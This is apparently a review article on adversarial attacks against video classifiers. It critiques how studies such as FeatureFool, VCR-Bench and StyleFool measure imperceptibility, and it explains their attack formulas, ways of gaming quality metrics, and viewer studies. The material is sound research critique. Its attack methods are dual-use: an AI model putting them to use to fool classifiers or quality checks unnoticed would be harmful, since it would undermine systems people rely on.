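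Tang and colleagues' formula divides by the total number of pixels, including those that the occlusion mask has set to zero. If the mask removes 30% of the picture, a uniform flicker scores 30% less, although viewers still see it everywhere. This matters most for the comparison with the first frame, because little of that frame may still be in view after a fast pan. An attack that disrupts the flow estimate could also enlarge the mask and lower its own score.

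None of these measures depends on the frame rate, so an alternation of ±4 levels has the same TI, thickness, roughness and NFC at any frame rate. At 25 frames per second, the alternation is easy to see on a plain screen, but at 120 it flickers at 60 Hz, which most people would see as steady light on an ordinary display.

The choice of frames can hide flicker completely. If brightness alternates on every frame and a classifier takes every second one, its clip contains only the bright frames or only the dark ones, and its TI is the same as if the video didn't flicker. To measure what viewers see, researchers should compute the score at the video's full frame rate.

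Finally, TI can't detect a visible pattern that stays still. Suppose an attack covers every frame with the same stripes, each 10 pixels wide and alternately 8 levels too bright and 8 too dark. In a still scene, the stripes add nothing to TI, however obvious they are. If the camera pans by one pixel per frame and the flow is perfect, they add about 5.6 over 16 frames, because warping shifts them along with the scene and they no longer line up from frame to frame. An attack that repeats one pattern therefore gets its best scores on videos with little motion. Tang and colleagues' own attack repeats one pattern, and they describe most UCF-101 videos as nearly static scenes.

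## A published case examined: the FeatureFool results

Tang and colleagues, who presented FeatureFool at the computer-vision conference CVPR in 2026, rely on PSNR, SSIM and TI together. PSNR and SSIM miss flicker, and TI misses patterns that stay still, so good results on all three might seem to cover the gaps. They say in the abstract that high quality on the three scores makes the attack "barely perceptible", and in the main text they call it "virtually imperceptible to the human eye".

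### How the attack works

The attacker needs a publicly available classifier and a source video, which can be chosen at random. Software estimates the optical flow in the source video and picks the frame with the most movement. It then applies guided back-propagation to that frame. This is a gradient calculation that discards negative values at each layer of the network, leaving a sharp map, G, of the details that most affect the model's output. The attack adds this map to every frame of the target video:

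attacked frame = original frame + Limit(α · G)

Here G runs from 0 to 1, where 1 is the full pixel range, and α sets the strength. Limit caps the change at the budget ε. Because G has no negative values, the pattern can only brighten the picture. The pattern repeats on every frame, so the attack doesn't depend on which frames a classifier samples. The attacker never queries the target model or refines the result in a loop.

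Tang and colleagues used a strength of 0.4, so a pixel value could rise by up to 102 levels unless ε was lower. They write that ε "ensures human invisibility" but don't give its value. It must have been higher than the usual 8 levels, because their lowest average PSNR at this strength, 28.6 dB, requires an ε of at least 9.5 levels. At full strength, PSNR fell as low as 10.3 dB, which requires an ε of at least 78 levels. If they used the same ε throughout, it was nearly ten times the usual value.

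### What the success rates support

The researchers attacked C3D and I3D with 100 randomly chosen videos per dataset, all of which the target model had labelled correctly. The typical error in the table is the square root of the mean squared error, calculated from the PSNR.

| Dataset | Model | Success rate | PSNR | Typical error (levels) | SSIM | TI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| UCF-101 | C3D | 70% | 29.0 dB | 9.0 | 0.88 | 3.17 |
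| UCF-101 | I3D | 74% | 30.0 dB | 8.1 | 0.89 | 3.29 |
| HMDB-51 | C3D | 72% | 29.0 dB | 9.1 | 0.88 | 3.68 |
| HMDB-51 | I3D | 73% | 29.4 dB | 8.6 | 0.89 | 4.35 |
| Kinetics-400 | C3D | 70% | 28.6 dB | 9.5 | 0.89 | 3.76 |
| Kinetics-400 | I3D | 72% | 30.2 dB | 7.8 | 0.87 | 3.66 |

With 100 videos, a success rate of 70% has a margin of error of about 9 percentage points. These rates also come from the easiest case, in which the pattern was made with a model of the same design and training data as the target. When the pattern was made with a model of the other design, the success rate was 64% to 68%. The drop is small, which is good evidence that the attack can work on a model the attacker doesn't have.

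The target models were fairly weak, however, and a weak model may be easy to fool with almost any change. Before any attack, I3D correctly labelled only 61.7% of UCF-101 videos and 47.9% of HMDB-51 videos. C3D reached 83.5% on UCF-101, compared with 96.1% for the C3D model in the surveillance attack.

The comparison also includes Sparse-RS, a rival attack from Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues (2020) that tries random changes to a small part of a picture and keeps those that help. They allowed it up to 10,000 queries in tests on photographs. Tang and colleagues list one query for it, which leaves little more than a random patch, yet it fooled C3D on 62% of the UCF-101 videos. FeatureFool's 70% is not clearly better in a sample this small. Tang and colleagues compared FeatureFool's map only with other maps derived from a model. Testing a random pattern of the same strength, repeated on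 every frame, would have shown how much of the success depends on the gradients.

The evidence for choosing the frame with the most movement is stronger. Attacks using a map from a randomly chosen frame succeeded 53% to 62% of the time, 11 to 17 percentage points below the standard version on the same dataset and model. PSNR differed by at most 1.3 dB between the two, so a stronger pattern is unlikely to explain the whole gap.

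### What the quality scores support

A PSNR of 29 dB is slightly below the 30.1 dB floor for a budget of 8 levels. It corresponds to a typical error of 9 levels, which could come from a faint change everywhere or from brightening 0.8% of the values by the full 102 levels. Brightening so few values by that much would leave bright marks on an otherwise clean picture. Guided back-propagation picks out details, so the real pattern is probably between these two.

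The SSIM scores don't support the claim either. They range from 0.87 to 0.89, well below the conventional 0.99 mark for indistinguishable pictures. Tang and colleagues formally require the attacked video to score within an "acceptable" range, but they don't specify the range.

TI favours repeated patterns. The tests at different strengths allow a rough estimate of the missing TI scores for the original videos. For C3D on UCF-101, TI was 2.42 at a strength of 0.1 and 3.17 at 0.4. A straight line through those points reaches about 2.2 at zero strength, which would mean that about two-thirds of the 3.17 came from the videos themselves.

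An earlier attack by the same lead author shows that a change can have a low TI and still be easy to see. In *Query-Efficient Video Adversarial Attack with Stylized Logo on Service Computing*, Tang, Cao and colleagues (2024) placed a logo near a corner of every frame. On HMDB-51, logos covering 5% to 6% of the picture had a TI of 3.14 against C3D and 3.40 against I3D when any wrong label counted as success. Both scores are better than FeatureFool's 3.68 and 4.35, although anyone can see a logo. The TI formulas printed in the two papers differ by a factor of two, but rival attacks tested in both have similar scores, so the papers probably used the same software. If the formulas are correct as printed, the logos' advantage is even larger.

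### Rival attacks with impossible-looking scores

FeatureFool's PSNR looks especially good beside those of competing attacks. The reported PSNR for Sparse-RS against C3D on UCF-101 is 4.3 dB, which is worse than the 6.0 dB that would result from turning an entire mid-grey video black.

A video's PSNR score implies a minimum share of pixel values that must have changed. The squared error of a pixel value cannot exceed 255², so a score of 4.3 dB means that at least 37% of the values changed, and the share is that low only if every changed value switched between 0 and 255. The table compares these minimums with the area that each attack covered in the logo paper, which used the same model and dataset.

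| Attack | PSNR in the FeatureFool paper | Minimum share of values changed | Area covered in the logo paper |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sparse-RS (random patch) | 4.3 dB | 37% | 5.0% |
| PatchAttack (coloured patch) | 6.7 dB | 21% | 6.9% |
| Adv-watermark (translucent watermark) | 10.1 dB | 10% | 5.4% |
| Bullet-screen comments | 15.8 dB | 2.7% | 7.3% |

Only the PSNR for the comments is consistent with the area they cover. Even the largest white squares in the PatchAttack tests by Chen, Wei and colleagues covered 16.9% of the picture, which is too little to produce a PSNR of 6.7 dB.

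The SSIM of 0.77 for Sparse-RS makes its PSNR harder to believe. If 63% of the picture was untouched and scored 1, the remaining 37% would have to average about 0.37, but areas that switch between black and white score close to zero.

The patches may have been larger in the FeatureFool tests. Another possibility is that the software measured PSNR only inside the patch. Sparse-RS pushes the values it changes to their limits, and replacing a patch with random values of 0 and 255 gives a PSNR between 3 and 6 dB within it. All six reported Sparse-RS scores, from 4.3 to 6.0 dB, fall in that range. If so, the whole-frame scores for a patch covering 5% of the frame would be about 17 to 19 dB. FeatureFool would still have the highest PSNR, but by roughly 11 dB instead of 25. Measuring only inside the patch doesn't explain the scores for the comments, which look like whole-frame measurements.

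### Doubling the strength

The attack's formula also limits how quickly PSNR can fall. Doubling α can at most double the change to each value, and the caps can only make the increase smaller, so PSNR can fall by at most 6.0 dB. But every reported fall between strengths of 0.4 and 0.8 is larger than that.

| Dataset | Model | PSNR at 0.4 | PSNR at 0.8 | Fall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UCF-101 | C3D | 29.0 dB | 17.9 dB | 11.1 dB |
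| UCF-101 | I3D | 30.0 dB | 16.1 dB | 13.9 dB |
| HMDB-51 | C3D | 29.0 dB | 15.1 dB | 13.8 dB |
| HMDB-51 | I3D | 29.4 dB | 17.7 dB | 11.7 dB |
| Kinetics-400 | C3D | 28.6 dB | 16.1 dB | 12.5 dB |
| Kinetics-400 | I3D | 30.2 dB | 12.2 dB | 18.1 dB |

A fall of 18.1 dB means that the typical error grew eightfold when the strength doubled. At lower strengths, the error grew proportionally less than the strength. Raising the strength from 0.1 to 0.4 should lower PSNR by about 12 dB if the caps rarely apply, but the reported falls are only 2.8 to 5.0 dB.

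Saving the videos in a compressed format adds error even when the pattern is faint, which could explain the small falls but not the large ones. If compression added a constant error to the UCF-101 videos in the C3D test, extrapolating from the scores at 0.1 and 0.4 would give a PSNR of about 24.5 dB at 0.8, far above the reported 17.9 dB.

There are other innocent explanations. The researchers may have used a different source video, and so a different pattern, at each strength. They may have rescaled the map in a way that the formula leaves out. Or a programming error may have made values above 255 wrap around to 0, turning bright pixels black. That would happen more often as the pattern got stronger, and would produce this kind of sudden drop. The saved patterns and a few pairs of original and attacked videos would show which explanation is right. With the code, anyone could also recompute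 the scores.

The tables contain smaller discrepancies too. SSIM for I3D on Kinetics-400 is 0.8731 in the main results and 0.8631 in the supplement, although the other numbers for that test match. Only the higher figure agrees with the claim that SSIM always exceeds 0.87.

Another table reports attacks on two AI models that answer questions about videos, VideoLLaMA2 and ShareGPT4Video, using 60 violent, criminal or pornographic clips. For one rival attack, the table gives the average of 7.5% and 10% as 12.5%. Some of the other rates don't correspond to whole numbers of clips, such as 44% of 20, though averaging over repeated runs could explain that. FeatureFool's own rates, which average 71% to 76%, do correspond to whole numbers of clips. Tang and colleagues report only success rates for this test, so their visual-quality scores cover only the action videos.

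### What would have made the claim testable

Tang and colleagues made this scrutiny possible by scoring all the attacks with the same measures on the same models and datasets, publishing example frames, and giving formulas for their metrics. They also reported results at other strengths, including some that weaken their case. At a strength of 0.1, PSNR was 32.8 to 35.0 dB and SSIM was 0.91 to 0.95, but the attack succeeded only 19% to 30% of the time. At full strength, it succeeded 95% to 97% of the time, with SSIM between 0.30 and 0.39. The researchers present 0.4 as a compromise between success and visual quality.

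Reporting the value of ε and the largest change made to any pixel would have shown whether the pattern is faint everywhere or bright in places. TI for the original videos would have replaced the rough estimate of two-thirds with a measurement.

Scores for small areas of the frame would help too. *Temporal-Distributed Backdoor Attack Against Video Based Action Recognition* (2023) reports such scores for attacks that train a model to respond to a trigger. One trigger, a plainly visible white square, had the highest average PSNR and SSIM, but its worst 28×28-pixel window scored relatively poorly. FeatureFool's lowest window score would show how conspicuous the brightest part of its pattern is.

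None of these figures would replace a viewing test, and neither the paper nor its supplement reports one. The lead author had already surveyed 100 people online to study the logo attack.

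## What a common benchmark shows, and attacks that optimise the quality score

The strange scores for FeatureFool's rivals would be easier to explain if researchers tested attacks with shared software. Plinskiy and colleagues built VCR-Bench for this purpose and described it in the proceedings of the November 2026 ACM Multimedia conference. It includes 30 video classifiers, 14 attacks and 10 defences, and uses one set of rules for loading videos, choosing frames and recording results. The published tests use 100 randomly chosen Kinetics-400 videos, with a budget of 8 levels for white-box attacks.

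### Three more quality scores

Besides PSNR and SSIM, the results include two scores that rely on machine learning. One is Netflix's VMAF (Video Multimethod Assessment Fusion), which combines measures of detail and damage within each frame with a simple measure of motion, using a formula fitted to viewers' ratings. A rating of "bad" corresponds to a VMAF of roughly 20 and "excellent" to 100, according to Streaming Learning Center's *Best Practices for Netflix's VMAF Metric*. The standard version assumes a 1920×1080 screen seen from three screen heights away, as Netflix explains in *VMAF v1*. Plinskiy and colleagues don't give the frame size they used to compute VMAF.

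LPIPS (Learned Perceptual Image Patch Similarity) passes two pictures through a neural network and measures the distance between their features. Identical pictures score 0, so lower is better. DISTS (Deep Image Structure and Texture Similarity) also uses a network's features but compares them in a way similar to SSIM. *Comparison of Image Quality Models for Optimization of Image Processing Systems* (2020) explains that DISTS was designed to tolerate one patch of grass in place of another. This makes sense for photographs but is risky for video, because if an attack replaced the grass with a different patch in every frame, each frame could score well even though the grass visibly flickered.

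### What the averages show

The main results table covers 19 of the 30 models. The average attack success rate ranges from 49.5% for TAdaFormer to 76.9% for R(2+1)D. Plinskiy and colleagues call the attacks targeted, but in every row accuracy under attack equals clean accuracy multiplied by the share of attacks that failed. This suggests that any wrong label counted as a success.

These averages combine very different attacks. In a separate table of seven attacks, five succeeded 87.5% to 93.0% of the time with no defence, while the other two succeeded 9.6% and 12.6% of the time. So the 19 models' average of about 65% isn't typical of any of the seven.

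The quality scores look good, but they disagree about which model's attacked videos changed most.

| Score | Range over 19 models | Least change | Most change |
|---|---|---|---|
| PSNR | 41.9 to 46.3 dB | MViTv2 | TAdaFormer |
| SSIM | 0.912 to 0.963 | MViTv2 | ILA |
| LPIPS | 0.035 to 0.100 | ONE-PEACE | TANet |
| VMAF | 90.9 to 97.5 | UniFormer | TimeSformer |

Attacks on TimeSformer have the lowest VMAF but rank tenth of 19 by SSIM. Attacks on C2D rank second by VMAF and thirteenth by SSIM. Someone looking for the least visible attack would choose a different one depending on the score, and the results include no viewer ratings to show which score is right.

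The PSNR figures are also higher than the squared errors in the same table imply. For ActionCLIP, the mean squared error is 8.53:

10 · log₁₀(255² / 8.53) = 38.8 dB

The reported PSNR of 43.9 dB implies a typical error of 1.6 levels, but the mean squared error implies 2.9. Across all 19 models, the reported PSNR is 5.1 to 6.4 dB higher than the value calculated from the mean squared error. Averaging the videos' PSNRs in decibels would explain the gap, because it gives extra weight to videos that barely changed.

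The scores also appear to include failed attacks, because Plinskiy and colleagues average over every attack launched. A failed attack that barely changed the video raises the average quality but is no evidence of how well successful attacks are hidden. Scores for successful attacks alone would be more useful.

Plinskiy and colleagues infer from TAdaFormer's poor quality scores that successful attacks on it have to be less stealthy. That may be true, but attacks on TAdaFormer also ran for 18.9 steps on average, compared with 11.0 for the AMD model, so some of the extra distortion may have built up because the attacks ran longer.

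### How the defences performed

The defences in the published table alter a video before it reaches the classifier. The first attack column below shows results for the iterative gradient-sign attack. Korhonen and You designed the second attack to fool software that rates picture quality. The third, StAdv, moves parts of the picture slightly instead of changing pixel values directly. The last two use LPIPS and DISTS as guides. The accuracy column is calculated from the published results for all the attacks except the LPIPS-guided one.

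| Defence | Gradient-sign | Korhonen and You | StAdv | LPIPS-guided | DISTS-guided | Accuracy without an attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 93.0% | 87.5% | 9.6% | 93.0% | 12.6% | 74% |
| Crop and resize | 87.5% | 24.5% | 3.9% | 87.7% | 4.0% | 74% |
| Flip | 92.6% | 85.2% | 10.1% | 92.6% | 14.3% | 74% |
| Blur | 92.5% | 49.1% | 8.6% | 91.0% | 10.0% | 68% |
| Rotate | 79.4% | 16.8% | 7.7% | 84.2% | 7.6% | 69% |
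| Shuffle frames | 92.8% | 66.3% | 8.8% | 93.3% | 7.1% | 74% |
| Temporal median | 94.6% | 87.8% | 12.3% | 94.5% | 14.0% | 70% |

Rotation was the most effective defence against the gradient-sign attack, but the attack still succeeded 79.4% of the time. Shuffling the frames lowered its success rate by only 0.2 percentage points. Shuffling also had almost no effect on accuracy without an attack, so these classifiers seem to make little use of frame order on Kinetics-400. This fits the earlier finding that TimeSformer lost little accuracy on that dataset when it made no comparisons across time.

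The temporal median filter made matters slightly worse. It replaces each pixel value with the middle value from neighbouring frames, so it should remove a change that appears in only one frame. The perturbations may have survived because they were similar enough in neighbouring frames, which would also mean less flicker. Or the attacks may have been adaptive, meaning the attacker took the filter into account when computing the perturbation. Plinskiy and colleagues used adaptive attacks where they could, but the table doesn't show which results are adaptive. Measuring temporal inconsistency in the attacked videos would help distinguish the two explanations.

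### When a score becomes the target

Most of the attacks described so far limit the size of the perturbation directly. An attack can instead use a quality score as a guide. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2022), in *Perceptual Attacks of No-Reference Image Quality Models with Human-in-the-Loop*, developed the method behind the benchmark's LPIPS-guided and DISTS-guided attacks. Their targets were programs that rate a picture's quality without seeing the original. For a classifier, the equivalent is to maximise:

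λ · J(X′, y) − D(X′, X)

As before, X is the original clip, y its correct label and J the loss. X′ is the attacked clip, D is a distance such as LPIPS, and λ sets the weight given to fooling the classifier relative to keeping the distance small. At each step, the software changes the clip in the direction that most increases the whole expression.

A good quality score is weaker evidence that changes are hard to see when the attack was optimised for that score. Every quality score misses some visible changes. An ordinary attack may produce such changes by accident, but optimising the score steers an attack towards them, because they help fool the classifier with little or no effect on the score. A good score then mainly shows that the optimisation worked.

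On a plain grey scene, for example, grain lowers SSIM far more than a uniform brightness change does, so an attack guided by SSIM would favour the brightness change. The attack could also brighten one frame and darken the next, producing obvious flicker while SSIM stays close to 1.

Zhang and colleagues point out that two pictures with the same distance score from an original may differ drastically in quality. They therefore used the scores only to generate candidates and asked people to make the final choice. For each of 12 pictures, they attacked four rating programs under four distance measures, with 32 values of λ for each combination, producing 6,144 altered pictures. Fifteen viewers saw each altered picture and its original for one second each, separated by half a second of grey, and said whether the two looked different.

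A picture passed if viewers failed to tell it from the original 75% of the time. The researchers then selected the passing pictures that most changed the program's rating. Nearly all the pixel changes in these pictures were smaller than 4 levels. In a separate example with a limit of 8 levels, the attack left visible noise. These results come from still pictures, some already blurred or compressed, so they don't set a safe limit for video, but they give reason to doubt that a limit of 8 levels guarantees an imperceptible change.

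In VCR-Bench, the LPIPS-guided attack succeeded 93.0% of the time and the DISTS-guided attack 12.6%. This difference doesn't show that LPIPS is a better guide for hiding changes, because the success rate also depends on λ, which Plinskiy and colleagues don't report. A heavy penalty for distance can prevent an attack from changing the video enough to work. The two attacks also probably weren't run on the same models and videos, because their results imply that accuracy without an attack was about 54% in the LPIPS tests and 74% in the DISTS tests.

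The paper also doesn't give separate quality scores for these two attacks. A low LPIPS for the first would be weak evidence anyway, because the attack was designed to achieve it. If the main results table includes this attack, as its description suggests, the average LPIPS scores there also partly reflect that optimisation.

### Raising VMAF without improving the video

*Hacking VMAF and VMAF NEG* (Siniukov, Antsiferova and colleagues, 2021) provides the clearest evidence that software can exploit a quality score. A search program tuned ordinary contrast, brightness and sharpness filters on 618 videos to get the highest VMAF score. The most effective filter, which adjusts contrast separately in each part of the picture, raised VMAF by a median of 50.2% and by as much as 218.8%.

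They then asked 114 people to compare original and filtered versions of six videos. VMAF favoured the filtered versions by 46% on average, but viewers chose the original in 58.3% of direct comparisons. Siniukov and colleagues interpret this as a sign that the versions were mostly indistinguishable. But the question was which version looked better, so people may have seen the difference and disagreed about which they preferred. The result is therefore poor evidence that the changes were imperceptible, though it does strongly suggest that the higher scores didn't reflect better quality.

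Kuznetsov, Aistov and Koroteev (2025), in *Towards properties of adversarial image perturbations*, used gradients to increase VMAF directly. Changing pixel values by no more than one level raised the score by as much as 10 points, more than the 6.6-point gap between the highest and lowest VMAF averages in VCR-Bench. An attacker might therefore use a small part of the allowed pixel change to raise VMAF, although Kuznetsov and colleagues didn't try to fool a classifier at the same time.

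With VMAF's usual cap of 100 switched off, one of their altered pictures scored 134 at a PSNR of 40 dB. At about 30 dB, the attack raised VMAF even more but left noticeable marks. They also tried to recover pictures from random noise by maximising VMAF, planning to stop when it reached 100, but judged the results unsatisfactory. They assessed visibility themselves and do not report using a panel of viewers.

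Netflix created another version, VMAF NEG ("no enhancement gain"), to stop filters from inflating the score. It is now the default mode, according to thenote.app's summary of *VMAF v1*. VMAF NEG is harder to manipulate, but Siniukov and colleagues still raised its score by up to 23.6%.

*On Optimizing Image Codecs for VMAF NEG* (Fingscheidt, Karabutov and colleagues, 2026) reports a more severe failure. In software that compresses pictures with neural networks, the researchers retrained only the decoder, which rebuilds the picture, to maximise VMAF NEG. For one decoder, the score rose from 79.8 to 85.1, while PSNR fell from 31.6 to 13.9 dB. Horizontal lines covered the picture, and ripples appeared around edges.

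To fix this, they optimised several scores together. When squared error made up 80% of the distortion penalty, and VMAF NEG and a version of SSIM 10% each, the same decoder reached a VMAF NEG of 82.2 with a PSNR of 31.6 dB. An attacker could use a similar mixture to avoid the worst blind spots of any one score. But none of the scores in the mixture would be an independent check, so researchers would need to test the result with a score outside the mixture or, better, ask viewers.

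The problem extends well beyond VMAF. *Applicability limitations of differentiable full-reference image-quality* (2022) reports that developers throughout the industry tune their products to quality scores, a practice that can make pictures look worse. The laboratory behind VCR-Bench also runs the MSU Metrics Robustness Benchmark, which tests more than 40 quality scores against nine attacks on the scores themselves.

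### Would a score that models flicker help?

Like PSNR and SSIM, LPIPS has no model of vision over time. VMAF does slightly better, but its motion measure compares only two consecutive frames. *ColorVideoVDP* goes much further by estimating what people see on a particular screen. It uses the screen's size, brightness and distance from the viewer to convert pixel values into light. It then separates the video into slow changes in brightness, fast changes in brightness, and two kinds of colour change, using filters that span 250 milliseconds, or about six frames at 25 frames per second.

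For each of these signals, the software compares the attacked video with the original at several levels of detail. It gives more weight to differences that people see easily and less to those that strong texture would mask. The fast channel should register alternating brightness but not a constant brightness change.

*ColorVideoVDP* combines the frames' differences from the original by squaring them, averaging the squares, and taking the square root. This dilutes a brief flash much less than an ordinary average does. If only one frame in 32 differs from the original, its difference is divided by about 5.7 instead of 32.

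The final score is easier to relate to perception than a value in decibels. Identical videos score 10, and a score of 9 means that about 75% of people would pick the original as better in a direct comparison. Under the same statistical model, a score of 9.5 corresponds to about 63%, and 9.9 to about 53%. If the prediction is accurate, people would pick the original over an attacked video that scores 9.9 only slightly more often than the 50% expected from guessing.

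*ColorVideoVDP*'s accuracy on adversarial perturbations is uncertain. The developers trained it on a large collection of pictures and on 336 videos with display faults, some of which varied over time. Seventy-seven people rated the videos by comparing pairs and choosing the less distorted one. On the developers' test collections, *ColorVideoVDP* predicted viewers' judgements better than its rivals, with VMAF second. Removing the fast channel made little difference overall, because the channel helped only on videos with faults that vary over time. Good results on compressed video therefore can't show that a score handles flicker well.

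*ColorVideoVDP* doesn't model eye movements, so it could underestimate how visible a fixed pattern becomes when viewers follow a moving object. It also doesn't model where people look or what they find annoying.

Attackers could also optimise the *ColorVideoVDP* score, because software can compute its gradient. Its developers found that optimisation worked well when the starting picture was already close to the original, as in most small-budget attacks. Optimising *ColorVideoVDP* should produce less visible changes than optimising SSIM, because it penalises flicker, but its score would no longer be an independent test of the result.

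None of the metrics listed for VCR-Bench is designed to measure flicker, and Plinskiy and colleagues do not report showing the videos to a panel of viewers. The software can export the original, attacked and defended videos for side-by-side inspection, so other researchers could run *ColorVideoVDP* on them or show them to viewers.

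## What people notice: viewing studies of attacked videos

Several research teams have shown attacked videos to people in addition to computing scores for them. Some asked viewers whether two videos differed, some asked whether a video looked natural, and some asked which of two videos was real. Only the first question tests whether a change is imperceptible.

### Altering a single frame

Hwang, Kim and colleagues (2020), in *Just One Moment*, attacked classifiers by altering one frame of a 32-frame clip. That frame stays on screen for 40 milliseconds at 25 frames per second, or about 33 milliseconds at 30. They altered it with 30 steps of the white-box iterative gradient-sign attack. They tested the attack on 4,000 Kinetics-400 videos against the models I3D, SlowFast and ir-CSN, a convolutional network designed to save computation.

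Some frames were much easier to exploit than others. In I3D, the easier ones were frames 3, 7, 11 and so on up to 31. The first layer of this version of I3D combines five frames at a time and moves forward two frames at each step. The next layer drops every second result, which leaves eight windows, each four frames after the previous one. The weights on the five frames in a window have average sizes of 0.01, 0.01, 0.02, 0.03 and 0.10, so the last frame has about 59% of the total weight. The vulnerable frames are the ones that come last in a window.

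SlowFast is most vulnerable at frames 1, 5, 9 and so on up to 29, which enter both of its pathways. The fast pathway reads all 32 frames, while the slow pathway reads only every fourth. ir-CSN is vulnerable throughout the clip because its early layers don't skip frames. With a budget of 16 levels, an attack on even its least vulnerable frame succeeded 75.4% of the time.

Hwang and colleagues also added random noise of up to 16 levels to one frame at a time. I3D and SlowFast showed the same repeating pattern, which suggests the pattern comes from the networks' design rather than the attack.

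The table gives the share of videos that the attack fooled when it altered the most vulnerable frame.

| Model | Altered frame | 2 levels | 4 levels | 8 levels | 16 levels |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| I3D | 31st | 0.83 | 0.95 | 0.99 | 1.00 |
| SlowFast | 29th | 0.73 | 0.90 | 0.96 | 0.98 |
| ir-CSN | 1st | 0.60 | 0.79 | 0.91 | 0.97 |

The published version, *Just One Moment* (Hwang, 2021), compares these results with the earlier sparse attack by Wei and colleagues, which fooled the same models at rates of 0.68 to 0.81. The one-frame attack did better in every case except against ir-CSN at 2 levels.

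The high rates depend on the attacker knowing which frames the classifier will read. In a live stream the attacker doesn't know this, so the researchers added one prepared universal pattern to four frames in every 32, spaced so that at least one always lands on a vulnerable position. This fooled the models more than 70% of the time, but with budgets of 32 to 64 levels. The viewing test covered only single altered frames with budgets of up to 16 levels, so it doesn't show whether people would notice the live version.

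### The same change as a still and as a video

The researchers altered four videos at each of the four budgets for each of the three models, which gave 48 attacked videos. Fifteen people watched each attacked video and its original one after the other, in random order, for three seconds each, with a grey screen in between. They said whether they noticed a difference. In some trials both videos were the unaltered original, which measured how often people reported a difference that wasn't there. The researchers repeated the procedure with the altered frames as still pictures, shown for two seconds.

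Hwang gives detection rates for two of the attacks on I3D. The table converts them into numbers of viewers.

| Budget | First example, still | First example, video | Second example, still | Second example, video |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 levels | 2 of 15 | 1 of 15 | 2 of 15 | 1 of 15 |
| 4 levels | 6 of 15 | 1 of 15 | 8 of 15 | 0 of 15 |
| 8 levels | 13 of 15 | 1 of 15 | 13 of 15 | 2 of 15 |
| 16 levels | 13 of 15 | 0 of 15 | 14 of 15 | 1 of 15 |

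At 8 levels, nearly everyone saw the change in the still picture, but almost nobody saw it in the video. The frame was on screen at least 50 times longer as a still, and in the video the surrounding frames may also have masked the change.

A detection rate means little without the false-alarm rate, because some people say "yes" more readily than others. Researchers often combine the two rates into a measure of sensitivity:

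d′ = z(detection rate) − z(false-alarm rate)

Here z converts a share into a position on the normal curve, in standard deviations from the middle, so 50% becomes 0. A cautious viewer who detects 40% of changes with 10% false alarms and a bolder viewer who detects 60% with 22% false alarms both have a d′ of about 1. A viewer who can't see the changes has a d′ of 0.

In the one-frame test, people reported a difference less often when comparing an attacked video with its original than when comparing two identical originals. As a group, they therefore showed no sign of seeing the change. This is better evidence that the change is imperceptible than any computed score, because the viewers had the original for comparison and knew to look for differences.

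The sample was only 15 people, however. If one in 15 detects a change, the true rate in the population could be anywhere from near zero to about 32%. The researchers collected 180 answers at each budget, but they all came from the same 15 people watching the same four scenes. Fifteen participants meet the minimum in the television-industry guidelines the researchers followed, but those guidelines are for judging picture quality, which doesn't require proof that a change is invisible.

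People may also not report a faint suspicion when asked a yes-or-no question. For comparison, the viewers judged videos altered by Pony and colleagues' flickering attack, and they detected these easily. If the obvious flicker appeared in the same session, it may have led them to ignore subtler changes. The comparison was still useful because it showed that the viewers were paying attention and that the screen could display a change over time.

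It is also a rare test of the flickering attack by people who didn't design it. Pony and colleagues had described their flicker as sometimes unnoticeable, and the result counts against any stronger claim that people can't tell the flickering video from the original. It doesn't settle whether someone with no original to compare against would notice the flicker, or would attribute it to the lighting.

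Papers on video attacks often print sample frames so that readers can judge the change. A printed frame makes a one-frame attack look more visible than it is during playback, but it makes an attack that tints whole frames look less visible, because print can't show flicker.

### StyleFool: a large change meant to look natural

StyleFool, by Cao and colleagues, instead recolours and retextures the entire video. In this three-stage attack, the attacker can see only the model's top label and its probability.

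In the first stage, software chooses a style image, a picture whose colours and textures the video will take on. It reduces the video's first frame to three main colours and searches frames from other videos for one with similar colours. This is meant to avoid unnatural results such as blue leaves. For a targeted attack, the software also gives priority to frames that the model already assigns to the target class.

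The second stage is style transfer. The software changes the video to minimise a weighted sum:

total = Σ (α · content + β · style + γ · smoothness) + λ · Σ flicker

The content term keeps each frame's features close to those of the original, so the scene remains recognisable. The style term compares how strongly different features occur together in the frame and in the style image, regardless of where they occur. The smoothness term penalises differences between neighbouring pixels, and the flicker term is a squared warping error between neighbouring frames. Four weights set how much each term counts.

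Restyling alone fooled the model in about half of the untargeted attacks. In the rest, a third stage estimates the gradient by querying the model and changes pixel values further, by up to 5% of their range, or about 13 levels. A targeted attack starts this stage from a video of the target class, as Jiang and colleagues' attack does, and ends with a video that differs from the restyled one by no more than the same limit. StyleFool succeeded every time, averaging 1,526 to 6,643 queries for untargeted attacks and 23,556 to 65,066 for targeted ones.

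### The starting point for the scores

Compared with the original videos, StyleFool's videos had an SSIM of 0.40 to 0.58 and a PSNR of 12.9 to 18.9 dB, which corresponds to a typical error of roughly 29 to 58 levels. The three other attacks in the same tests, which limit the change to each pixel or favour small changes, had an SSIM of 0.67 to 0.80 and a PSNR of 23.5 to 37.5 dB.

Cao and colleagues also computed the scores with the restyled video as the reference, so that they measured only the changes made after restyling. The table gives two of their results for C3D, with the attack by Jiang and colleagues for comparison.

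| Attack and reference video | UCF-101, targeted: SSIM | UCF-101, targeted: PSNR | HMDB-51, untargeted: SSIM | HMDB-51, untargeted: PSNR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jiang and colleagues, from the original | 0.79 | 28.5 dB | 0.79 | 30.5 dB |
| StyleFool, from the original | 0.41 | 13.0 dB | 0.58 | 18.9 dB |
| StyleFool, from the restyled video | 0.87 | 29.4 dB | 0.93 | 65.0 dB |

The last two rows describe the same attacked videos. StyleFool changes the picture far more than the competing method when the attacked video is compared with the original, but appears to change it less when compared with the restyled video. Cao and colleagues say that the higher scores from the second comparison show the best "indistinguishability" of all the methods. But an inspector would compare the attacked video with the original, and a casual viewer would have neither video for comparison. The higher scores are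 useful for studying the last stage of the attack, but not for judging whether people can see the whole change.

In the same paper, the first and last frames of a 16-frame clip have an average SSIM of 0.51. After a targeted attack, a frame scores 0.40 to 0.41 against its original, so by this measure the attack changes a frame more than the scene normally changes over the clip.

Cao and colleagues acknowledge that comparing unrestricted attacks with restricted ones on these scores could be unfair, since StyleFool is meant to look natural rather than stay close to the original. The objection is reasonable, but it means the case for StyleFool depends on its viewing study.

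### Does it look natural, and which one is real?

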